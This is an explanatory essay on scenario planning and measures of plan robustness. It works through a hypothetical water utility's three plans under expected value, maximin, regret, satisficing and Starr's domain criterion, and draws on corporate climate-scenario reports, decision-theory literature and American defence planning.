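# Does preparing for unlikely futures validate an existing strategy?

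## The argument from unlikely futures to the existing plan

Scenario planning means judging a plan against several possible futures, or scenarios, instead of a single forecast. A plan, or strategy, is a set of activities to which an organisation commits resources before it knows which future it will face. Companies, utilities and defence ministries often start scenario planning with a plan already built around the future they think most likely. When they then examine a future they think improbable, they often find that much of what they already do would be useful there too, and they conclude that their priorities are sound.

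*Wildcard scenarios*, an article on the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, The Strategist, concludes in general terms that if a business decision makes sense across a range of wildcard scenarios (improbable futures with large consequences), it is probably a good idea anyway. Companies have applied the same reasoning to their existing plans. The oil company ExxonMobil bases its business planning on its own projection that world oil demand in 2050 will be about 105 million barrels a day. Its *Advancing Climate Solutions 2026 Report* (2026) also lists much lower figures from other bodies, including an average of about 65 million in one family of climate scenarios from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and about 24 million in the net-zero scenario of the International Energy Agency (IEA). The company assesses its portfolio against a range of such outcomes and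 reports that it is well positioned "even under extreme, unrealistic third-party scenarios". The mining company BHP Billiton (2016) likewise "retested our portfolio and strategy" and found the portfolio resilient in an orderly transition to a world two degrees warmer. Both companies were assessing themselves, so these examples illustrate the reasoning but do little to support it.

The pattern also appears outside business. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Two-War Strategy Begins To Fade Away*, American force planners expected a force fit for two major regional wars to handle every lesser contingency. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* observes that work aimed at an early arrival of advanced AI also builds a research community that could turn to other problems if AI arrives late. It adds that delaying some of the work for the late scenario has drawbacks, a caution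 that the corporate versions lack.

### The argument in numbered form

Planners seldom write the argument out. In full it needs three premises:

1. The activities in the existing plan also bring benefits in unlikely futures.
2. Those benefits are large enough, compared with what other plans would bring in the same futures.
3. The check that found the benefits could have come out otherwise.

Conclusion: the plan is robust and should stand.

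A plan is "robust" here if it performs acceptably, by a stated measure, across a wide range of scenarios or probability estimates. Several measures exist, and which plan is most robust can depend on the one used.

Premise 1 is a factual claim. Planners establish it by asking what each activity in the plan would do in the unlikely future. They usually do this part well because they know their own activities in detail.

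Under Premise 2, the existing plan's benefits in an unlikely future must be compared with what the same money could have bought in that future, because money spent on one plan is not available for another. Without this premise, the argument could be used to endorse far too many programmes, including rival ones, since almost any large programme does some good in almost any future.

Premise 3 is about how the plan is checked. If planners choose the scenarios, assumptions and pass mark in a way that would let any plan they might have had pass, then passing gives them no reason to think better of their actual plan.

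A published corporate exercise shows how hard it can be to tell whether the second and third premises hold. ExxonMobil's *IEA NZE Scenario Analysis* (2022) carries the heading "Validating strategy resiliency". The company took the demand and prices for oil, gas and carbon from the IEA's net-zero scenario and modelled a business portfolio "that could result" under them. In the model, the company stops exploring for oil and gas in new basins, cuts spending on new developments, and puts more money into chemicals, carbon capture, hydrogen and low-emission fuels. Its modelled cash flow continues to grow. But this tests the portfolio the company would move to if the scenario came about, rather than the investments it had already committed to.

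The ability to change course can be a strength in a plan, but a check that relies on it has to show that the change would be possible in time and at an affordable cost. Here the company relied partly on the assumption that its low-carbon business would reach a market position similar to that of its current businesses. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie audited the model and confirmed that the calculations were sound and that the inputs matched the scenario. The audit is useful, but it does not show whether a different strategy would have done better in the same future.

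Some shareholders, led by Christian Brothers Investment Services (2022), asked ExxonMobil to go further with an audited report on how the net-zero scenario would affect the estimates and valuations behind its accounts. A similar proposal had won 49.4% support the year before. By 2026 ExxonMobil had stopped updating the exercise, calling the scenario obsolete because the IEA now regarded warming of more than 1.5°C as inevitable. This justification is open to question, because in 2022 the company had described the scenario's assumptions as extreme and used them as a test for that reason.

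The argument's conclusion also has two parts, that the plan is robust and that it should be kept, and either can be true without the other. A robust plan may still be worth replacing if another plan is just as robust and has greater benefits, and even a plan that is not at all robust may be worth keeping if the probabilities are firm and it does very well in the future that is almost certain to come.

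### Helping, being good enough and being best

Much of the argument's appeal comes from conflating three claims about how well a plan would do in an unlikely future.

- The plan *helps*: its payoff is better than that of doing nothing.
- The plan is *good enough*: its payoff meets a standard that somebody has set.
- The plan is the *best* one: no other available plan has a higher payoff in that scenario.

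A plan can help and still fall well short of any sensible standard. A plan that is good enough may be much worse than the best one available. In a sufficiently bad future, even the best available plan would not be good enough.

The claims also require different evidence. Planners can show that a plan helps by studying that plan alone. To show that it is good enough, they need a standard, preferably one they set before they saw the result. To show that it is best, they must work out what the other plans would do. This task takes the most work, and it is the one an organisation attached to its current plan has least reason to take on.

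In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) call an option satisfactory in a scenario when it does well enough there by some criterion, and robustly satisfactory when it does well enough across a suitably wide range of scenarios. A plan that is good enough in the one unlikely future its owners examined has therefore not yet been shown to be robust. Showing that requires testing the plan in many futures, or at least having a good reason to think that the few examined represent the rest. BHP Billiton, for example, developed four long-term scenarios, but its published portfolio analysis concentrates on the two-degree one.

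### Planning from one forecast and planning over many futures

Planners who can assign a probability to each scenario can calculate a plan's expected value. They multiply the plan's payoff in each scenario by that scenario's probability, then add the results. An improbable scenario has little effect on this value unless the payoff there is very good or very bad.

*Robust Strategies for Abating Climate Change* (Lempert and Schlesinger, 2000) describes the general method behind this calculation. Analysts list the possible actions, use a model to predict the consequences of each, rank those consequences on a scale such as money, and recommend the highest-ranked action. They express uncertainty as probabilities. For example, they might assign a 50% probability to a climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) of 2.5°C, and 25% each to 1.5°C and 4.5°C. They then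 run the model with these values and choose the policy with the best average result.

Lempert and Schlesinger grant that the method has worked for decades on many problems and that people can hold meaningful probabilities about one-time events. They object to basing a single optimal policy on such probabilities when the evidence for them is thin. A society has no single set of expectations, and parties to a dispute tend to choose probabilities that suit their existing positions. An optimal policy can also be brittle, doing best on average but failing badly when an improbable event with large consequences occurs.

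Lempert and Schlesinger would have planners start from a different question: "what actions should we take, given that we cannot predict the future?" A computer generates a large collection of plausible futures, and analysts test each candidate strategy in all of them, looking for one that never falls far behind the alternatives. An early study compared two fixed climate policies, one with no near-term cuts in emissions and one that held emissions near their 1990 level, with a simple adaptive strategy that began in between and could speed up if damages rose or cutting emissions became cheap. The adaptive strategy did significantly better on average than either fixed policy unless predictions were highly accurate, on the order of 95%. Lempert and Schlesinger rightly do not find this very surprising, since only the adaptive strategy could change course within the model. Defenders of forecasting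 can reply that governments revise most policies anyway. The study is better evidence that it is valuable to be able to change a plan than that one method of planning is generally superior.

How far we can rely on the probabilities depends on where they came from. Mogensen and Thorstad recall an older distinction between decisions under risk, where each outcome has a known probability, and decisions under uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown or even meaningless. Operations researchers now speak of deep uncertainty when the evidence does not support one agreed set of probabilities. A single problem may involve both risk and deep uncertainty. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) finds the best policy for each of 100 climate-economy model structures by averaging over the uncertain numbers within it. It does not average across the structures,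 about which there is no strong consensus. Instead, it compares the 100 policies by how much better one could have done knowing which structure was right.

Many scenario planners refuse to assign any probabilities because, as Lempert and Schlesinger report, people tend to give high probabilities to scenarios they are comfortable with and low ones to scenarios that trouble them, and then ignore the troubling ones. But a handful of scenarios without probabilities gives little basis for choosing between plans.

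The two approaches also differ in the order of work. According to *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a survey of models that combine climate and economy, the most common response to deep uncertainty is sensitivity analysis, in which researchers vary the model, the scenario or an uncertain value and check whether their results still broadly hold. Lempert and Schlesinger point out that researchers doing this first treat the model and data as accurate, then find the best policy, and only then change the assumptions. In Lempert and Schlesinger's own method, researchers accept from the start that nobody can predict the future, and then search for a strategy.

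The argument from unlikely futures works like a sensitivity analysis. Planners first choose a plan for the most probable outlook, then consider unlikely scenarios. Yet the argument concludes that the plan is robust, which is the sort of result meant to come from planning over many futures, where the existing plan is only one of several candidates.

### A water utility with three plans

In an invented example, a water utility must choose among three plans of equal cost: a reservoir, which it already favours; a mixed programme of leak repair and a pipeline link to a neighbouring network; and a desalination plant. The utility considers three scenarios. It assigns a probability of 80% to steady growth in demand, 15% to a long drought, and 5% to a collapse of demand, perhaps because the main industry leaves the region. The payoffs are net benefits compared with doing nothing, in arbitrary units.

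| Plan | Steady growth (80%) | Long drought (15%) | Collapse of demand (5%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir | 100 | 40 | 20 | 87 |
| Mixed programme | 90 | 70 | 60 | 85.5 |
| Desalination | 50 | 100 | -40 | 53 |

The last column follows from the others:

- Reservoir: 0.80 × 100 + 0.15 × 40 + 0.05 × 20 = 80 + 6 + 1 = 87
- Mixed programme: 0.80 × 90 + 0.15 × 70 + 0.05 × 60 = 72 + 10.5 + 3 = 85.5
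- Desalination: 0.80 × 50 + 0.15 × 100 + 0.05 × (-40) = 40 + 15 - 2 = 53

The figures have a plausible explanation. A reservoir serves a growing town well, but it runs low in a long drought, and most of its capacity lies idle if demand collapses. Repairing leaks saves water in any weather, and the link can bring water in during a drought or send it to paying neighbours when local demand falls. Desalination keeps working through a drought but is expensive in ordinary years, and a plant without customers loses money.

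The utility's board finds that the reservoir would help in both unlikely futures, with payoffs of 40 and 20. This is premise 1. When the board weights every future by its probability, the reservoir also has the highest expected value of the three plans, which looks like the comparison premise 2 requires. For premise 3, the table shows a loss for desalination if demand collapses, so the check could evidently produce unfavorable results. The board declares the reservoir robust and keeps it.

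The reservoir leads the mixed programme by only 1.5 points, and that lead depends on estimated probabilities. How far those estimates would have to change to alter the choice is a separate calculation. Of the reservoir's 87 points, 80 come from steady growth and 7 from the two unlikely futures, which contribute 13.5 points to the mixed programme's score. It is therefore unclear whether the board has learned anything from those two futures that supports its plan.

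## What it means for a plan to be robust

The water utility's board called the reservoir robust because it would do some good in a long drought and in a collapse of demand. Decision theorists and operations researchers define the word in several exact ways, and by most of these definitions the mixed programme is more robust on the board's own figures.

### Dominance, worst cases and regret

One plan *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. The board can apply this test without estimating probabilities, because a dominated plan cannot have the higher expected value however the scenarios are weighted. For example, the reservoir on the board's list has payoffs of 100, 40 and 20, so the board could reject a badly sited reservoir with payoffs of 95, 35 and 20. But none of the board's three plans dominates another, because the reservoir is best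 under steady growth, desalination in a long drought and the mixed programme if demand collapses.

Under the *maximin* rule, planners choose the plan whose worst payoff is highest. The worst payoffs are 20 for the reservoir, 60 for the mixed programme and -40 for desalination, so they would choose the mixed programme. In *Robustness Metrics*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) examine eleven measures of robustness and place maximin at the most risk-averse end of their scale, because it depends only on the worst case. A plan with a payoff of 61 in all three scenarios would rank above the mixed programme under this rule, even though its payoff would be 29 lower in the future the utility considers 80% likely.

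Other rules use more of the table, or a different part of it. *Maximax* compares the plans' best payoffs, and the reservoir and desalination tie at 100. The Hurwicz rule takes an average of each plan's best and worst payoffs, using weights the planners choose. The reservoir wins only if they put more than 80% of the weight on the best payoff. Laplace's rule treats all the scenarios as equally probable and compares the plans' average payoffs, which are about 73 for the mixed programme, 53 for the reservoir and 37 for desalination.

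A plan's regret in a scenario is the difference between its payoff and the payoff of the best available plan in that scenario. To apply *minimax regret*, planners find each plan's largest regret across the scenarios and choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

| Plan | Regret in steady growth | Regret in long drought | Regret in collapse of demand | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
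| Reservoir | 0 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Mixed programme | 10 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Desalination | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The board noticed that the reservoir would score 40 in a drought. Its regret is 60, because desalination would score 100. Minimax regret therefore compares each plan with the others, as premise 2 of the argument requires. The mixed programme again does best by this rule, because it never scores more than 30 below the best plan.

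Some analysts also use "regret" to mean the largest gap between a plan's performance in the best-estimate scenario and its performance in any other, a criterion listed in *Adopting robust decision-making to forest management under climate change*. By this measure, the reservoir's regret is 80, because its performance falls from 100 to 20, and the mixed programme's is 30. A plan can do well on this measure by performing steadily, even if it performs badly. For example, a plan that scored 10 in every future would have zero regret, even though the mixed programme dominates it.

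### Meeting a standard

Planners can also set a standard and count the scenarios in which each plan meets it. This is called a satisficing measure, after Herbert Simon's word for settling on an option that is good enough. In the water example, the count depends heavily on the standard.

| Standard (lowest acceptable payoff) | Reservoir | Mixed programme | Desalination |
|---|---|---|---|
| -40 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
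| 20 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 50 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 65 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 95 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

At a standard of 20, the reservoir passes in all three scenarios, and the board can call it robust. At 50, it passes only under steady growth, the scenario the utility designed it for. The mixed programme passes in all three scenarios at both standards.

A board that looks at the payoffs before it sets the standard can pick 20, the reservoir's worst payoff. Any plan passes in every scenario if the standard is no higher than its worst payoff. Even desalination does so at -40, a standard that counts some losses as acceptable. Almost any plan can therefore count as robust if its owners set the standard after seeing the payoffs. Applying the same standard to the rival plans gives some protection, because a lenient standard is easier for them to pass too. The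 reservoir doesn't pass in more scenarios than both of the others at any standard.

It helps if the standard comes from outside the analysis. McPhail and colleagues recommend satisficing measures where there is a hard constraint, as when a city's water supply must meet demand or a river restoration project must stay within a fixed budget. They suggest regret measures where the worry is overspending on infrastructure that proves unnecessary.

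Planners can also state the standard as a maximum regret. Researchers who use Robust Decision Making, the current name for Lempert's computer-based method, usually do this, and they call a strategy robust if its regret is small over a wide range of futures. Mogensen and Thorstad found no account in this literature of how small the regret must be. The choice of limit affects the result in the water example, where the reservoir passes in two scenarios if the board tolerates a regret of 50 and in all three if it tolerates 60.

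Another family of satisficing measures, which includes info-gap, starts from a best estimate of the future. Analysts then allow larger and larger errors in the estimate until the plan no longer meets the standard. The larger the error it can withstand, the more robust the plan. McPhail and colleagues set these measures aside as unsuited to deep uncertainty, because they test a plan only near one expected future and assume that uncertainty grows at the same rate for every factor. They are especially awkward for an organisation checking its existing plan, because it would start from the future it considers most probable, where the plan ought to do well.

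### Counting probability assignments

None of these measures, apart from Laplace's rule, openly uses probabilities. In the 1960s the operations researcher M. K. Starr proposed a measure that uses all of them at once. His *domain criterion* is for people who have no idea which scenario will occur. They consider every possible way of assigning probabilities to the scenarios, give each assignment equal weight, and choose the plan that has the highest expected value on the largest share of them. (McPhail and colleagues use the name "Starr's domain criterion" for a different measure, the share of scenarios in which a plan meets a standard.)

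With three scenarios, the possible assignments form a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty that one scenario will happen, and every point inside is a mixture of the three. Write *g* for the probability of steady growth, *d* for long drought and *c* for collapse of demand. The reservoir has a higher expected value than the mixed programme when

100*g* + 40*d* + 20*c* > 90*g* + 70*d* + 60*c*,

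which simplifies to *g* > 3*d* + 4*c*. Growth must be more than three times as probable as drought plus four times as probable as collapse. The assignments that satisfy this condition lie in a small triangle at the growth corner. It extends a quarter of the way along the side towards drought and a fifth of the way along the side towards collapse, so it covers 1/4 × 1/5, or 5%, of the whole. Desalination beats the mixed programme when 3*d* > 4*g* + 10*c*. The same method gives it 3/7 × 3/13, or about 10%, at the drought corner. The mixed programme is best on the remaining 85%.

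The mixed programme wins easily by Starr's criterion. But the utility's estimated probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% lie inside the reservoir's small triangle, because 0.80 is more than 3 × 0.15 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.65. The board should therefore build the reservoir if it trusts that estimate, but it has good reason to prefer the mixed programme if it has no idea which future is coming.

Most boards cannot defend a probability of exactly 80%, but they can rule out some figures. Mogensen and Thorstad apply the criterion only to the assignments that are consistent with the evidence. The result then depends on how much the evidence excludes. If the utility's records justify a probability of at least 60% for steady growth, the reservoir is best on 31% of the remaining assignments and the mixed programme on 69%. If they justify at least 70%, the reservoir is best on 56%, more than the mixed programme.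 So the 5% figure counts against the reservoir only to the extent that the utility is ignorant about future demand.

### Do these measures bring in probabilities unannounced?

Starr gave every probability assignment equal weight, and these weights look very much like probabilities. Starr described the measure as the probability that a randomly drawn assignment would favour a given plan. Mogensen and Thorstad see this as a problem for supporters of robustness, who usually turn to it because they doubt that the evidence supports any one set of probabilities. It would be strange to refuse to estimate the probability of a drought and then assign exact numbers to the credibility of each possible estimate.

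An older argument from the statistician Leonard Savage makes the difficulty worse. If the weights express how likely each assignment is to be correct, anyone can use them to average the assignments into a single set of probabilities. In the water example, equal weights give each scenario a probability of one third. A board that understood the weights this way would be committed to a one-in-three chance that demand will collapse, even though it had estimated the chance at 5%.

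Counting the scenarios in which a plan passes has the same problem, because it gives every scenario on the list equal weight. The operations researchers Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged in 1972 that their own robustness measure, which concerns the options a first decision leaves open, similarly amounts to Laplace's rule with a payoff of 1 for an acceptable outcome and 0 for any other. At a standard of 50, the reservoir passes in one scenario out of three. If the utility's analysts split steady growth into five variants with much the same payoffs, the reservoir would pass in five out of seven without being any better, because growth would take up more of the list.

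Mogensen and Thorstad offer supporters of robustness a possible reply. Weights over a set of possibilities are probabilities only if exactly one of the possibilities is correct. Some philosophers, including James Joyce, hold that when evidence is incomplete or ambiguous, even an ideally rational person should have imprecise opinions. On this view, the whole set of probability assignments represents those opinions, and no single assignment is correct. The share of the set on which a plan does well then measures how widely the plan is supported, not the probability that it will do well, so Savage's averaging cannot be applied.

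Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this reply will persuade, and they have reason to be. The measure may appeal to people only because they are treating it as a probability without noticing. Writers on deep uncertainty also often describe the probabilities as unknown, which suggests that a correct set exists but nobody has found it. Most importantly, the reply applies only to measures that count probability assignments. Analysts who use Robust Decision Making more often count scenarios, and exactly one scenario will turn out to be the real future. The objection seems harder to escape for that practice, both to methodologically sceptical readers and to Mogensen and Thorstad themselves.

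If every method involves weights, there is a case for stating them openly. The philosopher John Broome, whom Mogensen and Thorstad quote, gives similar advice on climate policy. He accepts that the evidence does not settle all the probabilities, but says policymakers should still make their best guess and maximise expected value: "do your best with probabilities and values". For the utility, this means building the reservoir, which has the higher expected value, by 87 points to 85.5.

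The main objection to Broome's advice is Lempert and Schlesinger's point that an optimal plan can be brittle. *Risk, Robustness and Water Resources Planning Under Uncertainty* (2018) raises a similar concern about water managers who invest until the marginal benefit of reducing risk equals its marginal cost. Investing this way may not guarantee robustness if, for instance, the climate changes.

How much the objection matters depends on the plan. If the utility builds the reservoir and demand collapses, it ends up 40 points worse off than with the mixed programme, but still 20 points better off than if it had done nothing. If desalination had been the plan with the 1.5-point lead, following the same advice would have exposed the utility to an outright loss for a very small expected gain.

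A planner who gives up on a single best guess still needs a workable rule for choosing a plan. One permissive rule accepts any plan that is best on at least one probability assignment consistent with the evidence. If the utility can exclude no assignments, all three of its plans qualify. A strict rule accepts only a plan that is best on every such assignment, and none of the three is. A more cautious rule picks the plan whose lowest expected value across the assignments is highest. If no assignments are excluded, this is maximin again. Mogensen and Thorstad object that such rules let one or two assignments determine the choice, however many others favor a different plan. They therefore look for a rule that takes account of how many assignments support a plan.

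### Good enough on most assignments, or best on most

Starr's criterion is one such rule. Mogensen and Thorstad class it as *robust optimising* because it counts the assignments on which a plan is best. *Robust satisficing* counts those on which a plan is good enough. In *What Makes A Good Decision?* (2011), the psychologist Barry Schwartz and his co-authors recommend robust satisficing when nobody can meaningfully specify the probabilities. They propose maximising "the robustness to uncertainty of a satisfactory outcome" instead of the expected value of the outcome.

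Here too, the choice of standard can change which plan does best. Suppose the water board requires an expected value of at least 50 and gives all probability assignments equal weight. The mixed programme meets the requirement on every assignment, the reservoir on 52% and desalination on 36%. If the board requires at least 85, no plan meets the requirement on many assignments, but the reservoir does slightly better than the mixed programme, at 4.7% to 4.2%.

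Someone who can compare all the plans has no obvious reason to settle for one that is good enough. Simon's satisficer looks at options one at a time and stops at the first that meets a target, which saves the effort of searching further. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that saving effort is not a reason to satisfice when all the options are already available to compare. A critic of info-gap methods argues in *The satisficing vs optimizing debate* that the contrast between satisficing and optimising is misleading, since analysts can rewrite a satisficing problem as an optimising one. On this view, the important question is what they optimise and what they merely satisfy. Mogensen and Thorstad grant that robust satisficing maximises the range over which a plan is satisfactory, but they do not think this makes it the same as ordinary optimising.

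Their own defence of satisficing comes from voting theory. They treat each probability assignment as a voter and each plan as a candidate. Under Starr's criterion, each voter names one favourite, as in plurality voting. Under robust satisficing, each voter approves every candidate that is good enough, and the one with the most approvals wins, as in approval voting.

Plurality voting is vulnerable to vote-splitting. In Mogensen and Thorstad's example, 60% of voters prefer a climate policy that combines a tax with a subsidy, and 40% prefer a tax alone. The combined policy wins when these are the only two options. But if the ballot offers two versions of it, with larger and smaller subsidies, and its supporters divide equally, each version gets 30% and the tax alone wins. Under approval voting, most supporters of one version would presumably approve the other too, so offering two versions would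 not make the combined policy lose.

The same thing could happen at the water utility if its engineers listed nine nearly identical versions of the mixed programme, with slightly different pipe sizes, and these split its 85% equally. Each version would be best on about 9.5% of the probability assignments, so desalination would win Starr's count with about 10%. The choice of what to build should not depend on how finely planners divide their options, which is largely arbitrary.

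Approval voting gives this protection only if the standard for approval stays fixed when the list of options changes. A standard based on regret can shift, because regret is measured against the best available plan. Minimax regret has the same weakness. Suppose somebody adds a speculative irrigation scheme to the utility's list, with payoffs of 160 under steady growth, -200 in a drought and -300 if demand collapses. Expected value, maximin and minimax regret would all reject it. But it raises the best payoff under steady growth from 100 to 160, so the mixed programme's largest regret becomes 70 while the reservoir's remains 60. Minimax regret now favours the reservoir, although neither plan's payoffs have changed.

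Lempert and his colleagues defend regret by arguing that decision-makers want strategies that will not look foolish in hindsight next to the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad give more weight to the problem of irrelevant options, and add that a fixed standard suits catastrophes better. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the planet uninhabitable, it would be a catastrophe even if no policy could have prevented it and every policy therefore had zero regret.

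Mogensen and Thorstad's case is strong where the aim is to avoid disaster. But a board reviewing an existing plan also wants to know whether the money could do more elsewhere, and comparing the plan with a fixed standard doesn't show this. At a standard of 20, the reservoir and the mixed programme both pass in all three scenarios, though the mixed programme yields three times as much if demand collapses. Mogensen and Thorstad allow for this by suggesting that robust satisficing could be necessary for a good choice but not sufficient. Planners would then choose among the passing plans on other grounds, for instance by discarding any that another plan dominates. They also concede that the voting argument shows only that approval voting is better than plurality voting. Some other voting method that uses no standard might be better than either.

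### How often the measures disagree

Different measures of robustness can favour different plans, even in a very small problem. The notes *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty* give the net benefits, in millions of dollars, of three dike heights under low, medium and high sea-level rise. The low dike yields 9, 2 and -6, the medium dike 3, 4 and 1, and the high dike -2, 3 and 8. Maximin favours the medium dike, whose worst result is a gain of 1. Minimax regret also favours the medium dike, whose largest regret is 7, compared with 14 for the low dike and 11 for the high one. Laplace's rule favours the high dike, whose average is 3, compared with about 2.7 for the medium dike.

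McPhail and colleagues looked for such disagreements in three larger cases. They used 72 plans for expanding the water supply of southern Adelaide, tested in 125 scenarios; 19 policies for operating Lake Como in Italy, tested in 28 scenarios; and 11 flood-protection plans for the Waas, a hypothetical river modelled on part of the Rhine delta, tested in 3,000 scenarios. For each pair of measures, they calculated the percentage of pairs of plans that both measures ranked in the same order.

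| Measures compared | Adelaide: water supply | Como: flooding | Como: irrigation | Waas: flood damage | Waas: casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret and 90th-percentile regret | 97% | 97% | 96% | 98% | 96% |
| Laplace's rule and minimax regret | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Maximin and minimax regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Maximin and maximax | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |
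| Maximin and peakedness | 8% | 50% | 23% | 38% | 47% |

The 90th-percentile version of regret agrees with minimax regret, as expected, because it uses a regret close to the largest instead of the largest itself. Peakedness measures the shape of the spread of a plan's results rather than how good they are, and it agrees with almost no other measure. Maximin and minimax regret are both cautious rules based on a single worst case. They agree on about nine pairs in ten or more everywhere except Adelaide, where they agree on fewer than half. Many of the Adelaide plans had a reliability of 0% in their worst scenario, meaning supply failed to meet demand in every year. Maximin ranks these plans as equal, while other measures can still tell them apart.

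McPhail and colleagues conclude that two measures tend to agree when they process the results in similar ways, and when one plan beats another consistently across the scenarios. They also claim that if one plan is ahead in every scenario, all measures will rank the two alike. This is true of measures based on high payoffs, but not of those based on steadiness, which can rank a plan with a payoff of 10 in every future above one whose payoff varies but is always higher. High agreement in the table also doesn't guarantee that two measures will pick the same plan, since they can agree on 95% of pairs and still differ on which plan comes first.

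The table contains no satisficing measures, but Herman, Reed and colleagues (2015) included them in *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?*, a study of urban water supply in the Research Triangle region of North Carolina. They found that analysts' choices of method, including how they measure robustness, lead to "substantially different planning alternatives". According to McPhail and colleagues, the study compared two regret measures with two satisficing ones, and the regret measures tended to agree with each other.

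The North Carolina utilities had set their own requirements: reliability above 99%, restrictions on water use in fewer than 20% of years, and a worst-case cost below 5%. In *Problem framing challenges for water systems planning under change* (2016), a presentation on the same case, Reed and Herman report that only one of the measures they compared, a satisficing measure that considered several requirements together, selected a plan that met all three. This is partly to be expected, since a measure built around requirements has an advantage when plans are judged by requirements. Still, if planners rely on another measure, the plan it ranks as most robust may not provide the service that the utility has promised.

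Different measures can agree. McPhail and colleagues also cite a 2007 study by Lempert and Myles Collins, which found that maximising expected utility, a precautionary approach and a regret-based version of Robust Decision Making gave similar results. When several measures select the same plan, planners have less need to decide which measure is right. In the water example, maximin, minimax regret, Laplace's rule and Starr's criterion all select the mixed programme, and the case for the reservoir depends on the water utility's estimate that steady growth is 80% probable.

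## When preparation for one future helps in another

Every measure of robustness the water board could use relies on estimated payoffs. The reservoir's payoffs of 40 in a long drought and 20 if demand collapses are estimates of *carry-over*, the benefit that preparing for one scenario brings in another. Premise 1 of the argument from unlikely futures is in effect the claim that the existing plan has some carry-over. That is usually true, but the amount varies widely and can be negative, as it is for desalination if demand collapses.

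### Resources and functions that several futures share

Some preparation for one future helps in another because the organisation can move resources between uses. Money is the clearest example. The utility can use unspent funds to pay for water tankers in a drought or to close a pumping station if demand collapses, but it can't use money it has already spent on a dam. Trained staff are nearly as flexible. An engineer who knows dams can supervise pipe repairs, though probably less well at first than an experienced pipe engineer.

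Planners who consider scenarios one at a time can easily overlook that they can't use these resources in two places at once. If a drought plan assigns the same twenty engineers to operate pumps and inspect leaks at the same time, the utility will be twenty people short.

Preparation also carries over when many futures require the same functions. In almost any emergency, an organisation has to find out what is happening, tell the public what to do, move supplies and settle who is in charge. Work on these functions is useful in many futures, which helps to explain why planners who look for benefits from preparing for an unlikely future nearly always find some. But a function that every future requires may not be enough for any of them. The utility's system for contacting customers would help in a drought, because staff could ask people to use less water, but it would not add to the supply.

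### First steps that keep later choices open

A first step can also help in several futures by leaving later steps open. Gupta and Rosenhead observed in *Robustness in Sequential Investment Decisions* (1968) that long-range investment plans often consist of separate investments spread over many years. The plan that looks best now may look much worse before the last investment begins, so the early investments deserve particular care.

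Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta later expressed this idea as a number. They distinguished a decision, which commits resources irrevocably, from the later stages of a plan, which an organisation can still revise. Their measure gives each possible first decision a score:

score = acceptable long-run plans still attainable after the first step ÷ all acceptable long-run plans

A long-run plan is acceptable if its result is close to the best available. The three researchers called the score "robustness", but it measures flexibility, unlike the payoff-based measures that share the name.

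Suppose the water utility's engineers look twenty years ahead and judge six systems acceptable:

1. a reservoir alone
2. a reservoir and leak repair
3. leak repair and a pipeline link
4. leak repair and desalination
5. a pipeline link and desalination
6. leak repair, a pipeline link and desalination

The utility can start only one component this year, and it cannot afford to abandon what it builds. It can therefore later choose only systems that include the component it starts with.

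| First step | Systems still attainable | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leak repair | 2, 3, 4 and 6 | 4/6, or 67% |
| Pipeline link | 3, 5 and 6 | 3/6, or 50% |
| Desalination | 4, 5 and 6 | 3/6, or 50% |
| Reservoir | 1 and 2 | 2/6, or 33% |

Leak repair scores highest, which fits the mixed programme's steady payoffs across the three scenarios. The measure is helpful because it doesn't require planners to estimate probabilities and it draws their attention to the one choice they have to make now.

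One weakness of the score, which Starr's criterion shares, is that it depends on how finely the engineers divide the list. If they count three possible dam heights as separate systems wherever a reservoir appears, there are ten acceptable systems, and the reservoir and leak repair each keep six of them open. The score also ignores how good each system is beyond being acceptable, and the harm that waiting could do. A utility that builds nothing this year may keep all six of the original systems attainable and score 100%, yet have no new supply when a drought begins. This is a good reason to use the score to supplement other criteria, as its inventors proposed. An open option yields carry-over only if somebody notices in time that the future has changed and acts on it.

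### What defeats carry-over

Specialised equipment is the most obvious obstacle, because the more precisely it fits one future, the less likely it is to suit another. A desalination plant, for example, is designed to turn seawater into drinking water at a steady rate, and a town that has lost half its customers has no use for it. Specialising is not necessarily a mistake, since a close fit often makes the equipment good at its main job.

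An unsuitable doctrine can do more damage than unsuitable equipment. Doctrine usually means an organisation's settled view of what the problem is and how to respond to it. Unsuitable equipment mostly sits idle, but staff who follow an unsuitable doctrine may misuse good resources. Suppose the utility's operating manual, written for a growing town, requires staff to keep the water pressure high in every district. High pressure forces more water out through leaks, so in a drought, well-trained staff who followed the manual would run the reservoir down faster than staff who had never read it.

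Carry-over can also fail because a single cause disables several plans at once. Suppose 30 of the 70 points that the mixed programme earns in a drought come from the neighbouring network's water. If the same drought empties the neighbour's reservoirs, the payoff falls to 40, no better than that of the utility's own reservoir. The reservoir's lead in expected value would then grow from 1.5 points to 6. The neighbour's water and the local supplies depend on the same rain, so planners who treat the link as a separate safeguard are mistaken.

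### The "lesser included case" in American defence

American defence planners have used the term "lesser included case" for a smaller conflict that a force prepared for a bigger one should be able to handle without separate preparation. Stout (2014), in *(W)Archives*, suspects that the idea, if not the phrase, came out of the First World War. After fighting the German army, General Pershing oversaw a rewrite of the US Army's doctrine. The resulting Field Service Regulations of 1923, which stayed in force until 1939, took a modern, fully equipped opponent as their standard. According to their preface, an army able to defeat such an opponent "will prove adequate to any less grave emergency with which it may be confronted".

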